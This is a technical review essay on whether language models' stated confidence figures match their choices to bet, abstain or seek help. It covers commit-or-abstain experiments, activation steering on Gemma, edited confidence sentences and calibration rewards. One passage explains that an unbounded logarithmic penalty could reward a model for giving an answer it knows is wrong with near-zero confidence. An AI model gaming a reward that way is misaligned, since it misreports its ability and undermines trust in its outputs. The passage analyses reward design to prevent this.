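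Yamin and colleagues trained their models on some descriptions of a decision and tested them on others, such as insurance, trading and a choice between a sure payment and a risky one. The training carried over well to new subjects but less well to new kinds of payoff. When asked to reason in writing, some models trained to write out the calculation did worse on an unfamiliar kind of payoff than they had before training. They had learned the calculation partly as a procedure for particular wordings.

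An external rule avoids these problems because it always does the same calculation. In another experiment by You and colleagues, eight models could answer trivia questions themselves or use a larger model's stored answers. A rule that compared the expected scores of the two options earned 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models' own decisions. The rule did no better when it used the model's confidence in each answer than when it used the model's average accuracy. Most of the gain therefore came from weighing the points at stake correctly, not from better use of confidence.

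### Separating the explanations

Disagreement between tasks has at least three possible explanations: the model doesn't use the same confidence signal in each task, it makes arithmetic errors with the payoffs, or it has habits tied to the wording. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Control | No shared signal | Poor arithmetic | Wording habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank the same answers by implied confidence in each task | The orders are unrelated | The orders are similar | The orders are similar, unless the habit fixes every choice |
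| Give the model its chance of being right | Choices become correct | Choices stay wrong | Choices still depend on wording |
| Swap labels or reword the offer without changing its value | No systematic change | No systematic change | Choices change |

A model can have more than one of these problems, as those tested by You and colleagues did. The first control also needs a measure of noise. If repeated bets on the same answers agree only weakly with one another, bets and requests for help cannot agree strongly either. Part of that noise comes from differences in the model's reasoning from one run to the next. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half the variation in the answers for a given case. An experimenter can reduce this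 noise by having the model reason once, then copying the conversation and giving a different task in each copy.

Another check is whether a model's choices use information that its stated probability leaves out. If the stated probability is the belief behind a choice, the choice should not help predict the outcome once the probability is known. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) uses this as a test. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of disease and refers half of them for tests. If 45% of the referred patients and 15% of the others turn out to be ill, the model's choices used information missing from its stated probability. Smolin and Wilder applied a version of this check to their fitted beliefs and found that the choices of capable models usually contained little information beyond those beliefs.

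A full test of implied confidence would combine these controls on a fixed set of answers. For each answer, the experimenter would offer sure rewards, bets, a teammate and a paid expert, with terms that make the best choice change at confidence levels of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. A model that is 72% confident should keep its answer when offered a sure 0.7 points and withdraw it when offered 0.8. It should accept a bet that risks 2.33 points to win 1 but refuse one that risks 4. It should also ask an expert who is right 90% of the time and charges 0.1 points, since the expected score after the fee is 0.8. The experimenter could estimate one probability for each answer from two of the tasks and use it to predict choices in the other two.

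If the predictions fail, the pattern of errors can help identify the cause. A general bias towards betting should shift the log-odds of every answer by about the same amount. For example, a bias that raises an implied confidence of 60% to 80% would raise 40% to 64%. If the shifts vary between answers by more than noise explains, that would suggest that betting and asking for help depend on different signals.

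## What a stated confidence figure reports

A model that states 90% confidence may keep its answer for at least three reasons. It may act on the figure it wrote. The same internal state may produce both the figure and the decision to keep the answer. Or the question may have a visible feature, such as a famous name, that leads the model to write high figures and keep its answers, whether or not they are likely to be right. Stated confidence predicts behaviour in all three cases.

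An experimenter can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. If the written figure matters, editing it alone should change the choice. If a shared internal state matters, altering that state should change the choice even when the model cannot see the figure. If visible features matter, changing them should change both the figure and the choice even when accuracy stays the same. Comparisons between sources of uncertainty therefore need questions matched for accuracy. Altering the internal state does not rule out visible features, because a model's internal activity also carries information about them.

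Smolin and Wilder fitted one hidden belief to a model's reports and choices, which assumes that both come from the same source. They caution that a model does not necessarily choose by first reproducing the probability it would state and then applying a decision rule to it.

### Answer, confidence, then a choice

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, published in June 2026, Dharshan Kumaran had models decide whether to commit to an answer without seeing the confidence figure they had given it. Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B first answered multiple-choice questions without writing out any reasoning. The questions came from SimpleQA, with four options each, and MMLU-Pro, which had harder science questions with ten options each. In a separate prompt, each model saw the question and its own answer and rated the chance that the answer was right,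 either on a ten-grade scale or as a whole number from 0 to 100. Another prompt then showed only the question and answer and asked the model either to commit, meaning the answer would be shown to a user, or to abstain. No earlier prompt mentioned this choice.

In the earlier four-phase study by Kumaran and colleagues, a model's answer could change between the rating and the choice. In this study, the rating and the choice concern the same answer. The models abstained on 6% to 83% of the questions, depending on the model and the question set. In every case, they abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points.

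Kumaran then asked whether each confidence measure was better at predicting the choice or at predicting correctness. The AUROC for abstention is the probability that a randomly chosen answer the model commits to has higher confidence than a randomly chosen one it withholds. The decision–truth gap is

gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

A positive gap means that confidence separates committed answers from withheld ones better than it separates right answers from wrong ones.

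| Model | Ten-grade rating: SimpleQA | Ten-grade rating: MMLU-Pro | Token probability: SimpleQA | Token probability: MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.23 | +0.12 | +0.14 | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.26 | +0.18 | −0.04 | +0.02 |
| GPT-4o | +0.12 | +0.14 | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3 235B | +0.10 | +0.05 | −0.06 | −0.05 |

The gap for the ten-grade rating was positive in every case. Token-probability confidence, rescaled to match accuracy, showed no reliable gap, with a median of about +0.02. The gap for 0-to-100 ratings ranged from −0.05 to +0.25. These ratings were useless for Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, where more than 98% of them were 100.

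The models abstained less when a second prompt left out the warning to be careful. GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%. The gaps for stated confidence remained, so they do not depend on the warning.

The gap can be positive even when stated confidence measures only correctness. The well-calibrated model in the earlier example states 90% on half of its answers and 60% on the other half, and its AUROC for correctness is 0.70. If it commits to every 90% answer and withholds every 60% answer, its AUROC for abstention is 1 and the gap is +0.30, larger than any in the table, even though its figures are only accurate estimates of correctness. The gap arises because a threshold on stated confidence makes abstention perfectly predictable from the stated figure, while even a well-calibrated figure can't predict which of the 60% answers will be right.

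### Error or a disposition to commit

Kumaran recognises this problem and compares two accounts of the gap. In both, stated confidence is an estimate of correctness plus a second component, and the model abstains when the total falls below a threshold. The second component is random error in one account, and in the other it is a disposition to commit that is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

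To distinguish between them, Kumaran removed the estimate of correctness from the rating and examined the remainder. Token-probability confidence stood in for that estimate because it separated right answers from wrong ones better than the ten-grade rating did (AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, against 0.53 to 0.65). For each model and question set, Kumaran fitted a straight line predicting the rating from token-probability confidence, then subtracted the prediction from the rating. A rating of 85% where the line predicts 75% leaves a remainder of +10 points. Kumaran expected the remainder to predict neither correctness nor abstention if it was only error, and abstention alone if it was a disposition to commit.

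The remainder predicted abstention in all eight combinations of model and question set, with a median AUROC of 0.64. It predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median AUROC of 0.49. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence partly reflects a separate disposition to commit to an answer.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because on the first account the model compares its stated confidence, including the error, with the threshold, so the error affects the choice too. Suppose the model's answers have either a 60% or an 80% chance of being right, its stated confidence is equally likely to be 15 points too high or 15 points too low, and it commits when its stated confidence is at least 70%.

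| Chance of being right | Error | Stated confidence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +15 | 75% | Commits |
| 60% | −15 | 45% | Abstains |
| 80% | +15 | 95% | Commits |
| 80% | −15 | 65% | Abstains |

Subtracting the true chance leaves only the error, which predicts every choice but carries no information about correctness. That pattern was supposed to reveal a disposition. The same happens with less tidy numbers. If the error is Gaussian and varies as much as the estimate, and the model withholds half its answers, the error alone predicts abstention with an AUROC of 0.83, higher than any of the eight AUROCs Kumaran found for the ten-grade rating. As Kumaran defines them, the two accounts use the same equation and differ only in what they call the second term.

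The rating and the choice came from separate prompts, so the analysis rules out errors that occur only when the model turns its judgment into a rating. Such errors could not affect the choice. The rating and the choice must therefore share something that token probabilities leave out, which could be a disposition to commit, a mistaken belief about the answer or a response to some feature of the question.

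Kumaran also gives weight to cases where the remainder's AUROC for correctness fell below 0.5. In three of the eight combinations it was between 0.40 and 0.42, so answers with a lower remainder were more often right, although the model withheld them more often. If the remainder carried extra evidence of correctness, those answers would have been right less often. But the subtraction can produce this reversal by itself. When a model gives nearly every answer the same rating, the remainder is that rating minus a prediction that rises with token probability, so it ranks the answers in reverse order of token probability. For example, Gemma 4 rated nearly every MMLU-Pro answer 100, and the AUROC for correctness was about 0.79 for token probability and about 0.21 for the remainder. A ten-grade scale also produces many ties, so the same effect probably contributed to the three reversals.

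A separate regression is better evidence that the ratings add little information about correctness. When Kumaran predicted correctness from all three measures together, token-probability confidence alone accounted for 42% to 87% of the explained variation, while a stated measure alone typically accounted for about 2%. How much the ratings add about abstention depends on the model. After Kumaran controlled for correctness and token-probability confidence, the ten-grade rating kept 92% of its power to predict abstention on SimpleQA for Gemma 4, but only 17% for GPT-4o.

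Distinguishing a disposition to commit to an answer from a mistaken belief that it is correct would require an experiment that changes the reasons for committing but not the evidence. If the model learns before stating its confidence that a wrong answer will be heavily penalized, its disposition to commit should weaken. Its stated confidence should then fall if it reports that disposition, but stay the same if it reports an estimate of correctness. In RiskEval, which comes close to this test, stated confidence stayed flat as the penalty rose. But abstention barely changed either, so the models' disposition to commit may not have weakened.

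### Models that reason before answering

Kumaran repeated the study with four models that write out their reasoning: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in thinking mode. The models answered questions from SimpleQA, MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA (a difficult graduate-level set) and Humanity's Last Exam. The gap for the ten-grade rating was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of +0.16. The exception was Kimi K2 Think on Humanity's Last Exam, at −0.08.

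For these models, the rating and choice prompts both included the reasoning. If a model had written that it was guessing, that text, rather than a hidden state, could have caused both the rating and the choice. The residual analysis is also weaker here, because token probabilities predict correctness poorly once a model has reasoned its way to an answer. In most of the combinations where Kumaran could measure it, token-probability confidence explained almost none of the variation in abstention, so subtracting it removed very little.

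A confidence rating also depends on the context in which the model gives it, not only on the reasoning being rated. In an experiment in *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a model rated its confidence in identical partial solutions, and its average rating was higher when the prompt contained additional material than in the baseline context. A rating obtained in one conversation may therefore differ from the one the model would give in the conversation where it acts.

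### The state behind the figure

Evidence for a shared internal state comes mainly from Google's Gemma models. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated when Gemma 3 27B computes its confidence. Their prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating. Gemma processes text from left to right, so its activity at the line break can't depend on the request that follows.

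The researchers nevertheless found that they could raise or lower the rating by steering the activity at the line break. In another test, they replaced that activity with activity from a different question. Activity from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, while a swap between two high-confidence answers had much less effect. If the line break held only the content of the answer, both swaps should have had about the same effect. Gemma therefore seems to evaluate an answer as it finishes writing it and to use that evaluation when asked for a rating.

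Kumaran's later study examined Gemma 4's activity at the same point, just after the answer. A probe trained on this activity predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later abstain, compared with about 0.82 for all three confidence measures together. A similar probe for correctness reached only 0.66.

A probe at the end of the question, before the answer options, predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.68, so features of the question explain part of the choice to abstain. The AUROC later rose to 0.94, and Kumaran attributes most of that rise to the model having answered. But the model had also processed the options by then, and confusingly similar options could have made it both less confident and more likely to abstain.

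*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) controls for one visible feature, the popularity of the person or thing a question is about. On facts that models were less certain of, a model's stated confidence predicted whether it would follow a misleading text, but popularity did not. On facts that models were more certain of, both predicted it. Popularity is only one of many visible features, so this result makes the third explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

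The activity after Gemma 4's answers formed two clusters along the probe's direction. The smaller cluster contained 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% on which the model abstained. Kumaran interprets this as a nearly yes-or-no signal that exists before the model is told it can abstain. The signal can't be a settled decision, though, because Gemma 4 abstained on only 3.3% of the same questions when the warning was removed from the later prompt. The activity after the answer was the same in both cases, so the later prompt must help set how much doubt is needed to abstain.

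Kumaran also tested whether this activity affects the choice. Unlike in the earlier steering experiment on Gemma 3, the pattern came from the phase before the choice. The pattern was the difference in average activity between the 100 answers with the highest ratings and the 100 with the lowest. Kumaran built a second pattern from token-probability confidence and removed from the first what they shared. The remainder should reflect stated confidence but not token probability.

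On 200 other questions, Kumaran added or subtracted this pattern at the end of the prompt for the choice. Pushing towards low confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more often, and pushing towards high confidence made it abstain less often, though only slightly, perhaps because it already abstained so rarely. Because these effects were opposite, general disruption is unlikely to explain them. The part of the token-probability pattern that did not overlap with stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained.

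This is good evidence for the shared-state explanation in one model. Kumaran could not repeat the separation in Gemma 3, where the two patterns were almost the same. The model never saw the written figure when choosing, so the result doesn't show that the figure causes the choice, and Kumaran doesn't claim that it does. Tran adds that the research doesn't establish what happens to these signals after a user replies.

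### Editing the figure

An experimenter can directly test whether a written confidence figure affects a model's later choices by changing the figure. Suppose a model answers a question and writes that it is 90% sure. The experimenter copies the conversation, replaces 90% with 40% in one copy, and in both copies offers a guaranteed 0.7 points for withdrawing the answer. The question, the answer and any reasoning are the same, so a difference in how often the model withdraws must come from the number.

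Such an effect would show that the model can use a number in the prompt, but not that it normally uses its own figures. Models follow false documents, opinions from advisers and claims about their own chance of being right. The model might likewise follow an edited "40%" just because it is in the prompt.

*Nudgeability* is the closest to this experiment, but it uses sentences instead of numbers. Saxena and Upadhyay added either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" to the end of a model's own reasoning. The model could then reason further before it answered or called a tool for help. In all 18 combinations of nine open-weight models and two question sets, models called the tool more often after the sentence that expressed doubt. The difference was larger in DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, at 53 to 70 percentage points.

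Their controls suggest that much of this effect comes from models following the text. When the sentence described an expert's confidence instead of the model's, it still changed how often models called the tool, although the first-person version had at least as large an effect in 16 of the 18 combinations. Sentences expressing doubt also led models to call the tool largely regardless of whether they needed it. At the median, the share of changed decisions that suited the model's ability to answer unaided was only about 2 points higher than if the same number of changes had been spread across questions at random. Without any added sentence, models in 17 of the 18 combinations called the tool more often on questions they got wrong unaided than on those they got right. Their tool calls therefore reflected some useful information about their own ability, but that information had little influence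 on which decisions the sentence changed.

Even a neutral sentence can greatly change how often a model searches. Qwen3-32B called the search tool on 77% of one set of yes-or-no questions when nothing was added, 96% after the sentence expressing doubt, and 57% after the confident sentence. The rate was lowest, at 45%, after the neutral sentence "This is the answer I arrived at." An experimenter who compared only the confident sentence with no sentence would have attributed the fall from 77% to 57% to the expressed confidence, although a neutral sentence can also cause a drop.

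Inserted text has less influence when a model already leans strongly towards an action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tested the effect of inserting a sentence into an agent's reasoning which said that its second-choice action was the right one. The more probable the agent's intended action was when the sentence was inserted, the less often it switched, with a rank correlation of −0.42. Part of this was due to timing, since agents become both surer and harder to redirect as they reason, and controlling for how far the reasoning had progressed reduced the correlation to −0.18. An experiment with edited confidence figures should therefore insert them at the same point each time and compare cases where the model was equally inclined to keep its answer.

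*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) puts numerical probabilities in its prompts. One prompt describes a patient and gives a reference probability that the patient has a condition. Another uses the same wording but gives the probability that the model itself stated in a separate conversation. Comparing the two shows how a model responds to different supplied probabilities. But both prompts say only that the probability "has been estimated", so the model has no reason to treat the second figure as its own.

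None of these studies replaces a model's own written percentage with another and leaves everything else unchanged. A full experiment would need several versions of the same conversation:

- one that keeps the model's original figure;
- one that removes it;
- one that changes it;
- one that attributes the changed figure to another model;
- one that says the changed figure was picked at random.

Comparing the original figure with no figure shows whether writing the figure down normally makes a difference. If a changed figure has the same effect when attributed to another model, the model is treating it like information from any other source. If it still has that effect when described as random, the model is simply following the number.

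Lowering the confidence figure should change the choice only if the figure falls below the sure reward. With a sure reward of 0.7, lowering it from 90% to 75% should not change the choice, but lowering it from 75% to 60% should. A model that withdraws more answers after both changes is reacting to a lower number without comparing it with the reward. If a model reacts to neither change, the result would be hard to interpret, because the small models Moon tested mostly failed to compare a supplied probability with a threshold.

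The written figure is most likely to matter when a model calculates with it. Yamin and colleagues told models to settle on a probability, then use it to work out the expected value of each option. In one of their worked examples, the decision-maker can pay 50 to avoid a 20% chance of losing 300. The expected loss is 60, so paying is better. If an experimenter changed the 20% to 10% partway through such a calculation, the expected loss would be 30, and a model that continued the arithmetic correctly would refuse to pay. The written figure would then affect the choice, but this effect would not carry over to choices the model makes without calculating.

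Some developers put confidence figures in the conversation on purpose. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) describes a method that computes a score from each answer's token probabilities and records it in the conversation history, so that the model can take it into account when a user pushes back. Relying on the written score is useful here, provided the score is a good guide to correctness.

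### Training the figure

Training can tie stated confidence more closely to correctness. The usual reward for training models to reason is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so guessing costs nothing. Damani and colleagues, in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), added a penalty for inaccurate confidence. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and its reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

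where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The slope of the average reward with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals the true probability p. It is then p², which rises with p, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

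*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a logarithmic penalty, which also favours honest figures, could reward deliberate mistakes because it has no upper limit. With a natural logarithm, an honest model with a 50% chance of being right would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, but it could score about 0 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating almost no confidence in it. Under the squared penalty, the honest answer averages 0.25 and the deliberate mistake scores 0.

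Damani and colleagues found that their reward greatly improved calibration without much loss of accuracy, both on questions like those in training and on new kinds of question. Their method also did better than separate classifiers trained to assign confidence afterwards. Ordinary training with right-or-wrong rewards made calibration worse.

The reward has a direct connection with action. Suppose an outside rule draws a sure reward s at random between 0 and 1, keeps the model's answer when q exceeds s, and takes the sure reward otherwise. The average score is

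pq + (1 − q²)/2

which is also highest when q equals p. In fact, it equals half of 1 + p minus the average squared penalty. For a given answer, lowering the penalty is therefore the same as making the figure more useful to such a rule. But the rule makes the choice. The reward never gives the model a decision of its own to make, so it does not teach the model to follow its figure.

Yamin and colleagues trained models on the decision instead, and the models improved most on decisions like those in training. Kumaran suggests a third target, the internal state that seems to produce both the rating and the choice. Current training may reward signals that regulate caution and style whether or not they match the correctness of the answer, though Kumaran's experiments do not test this.

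Running the commit-or-abstain study before and after training with the reward of Damani and colleagues would test whether training improves the shared state or only changes how the model writes its confidence figure. If training improves the shared state, the model should also get better at withholding wrong answers, even though the reward does not score abstention. If training changes only the written figure, stated confidence should predict correctness better, but the model should withhold the same answers as before.
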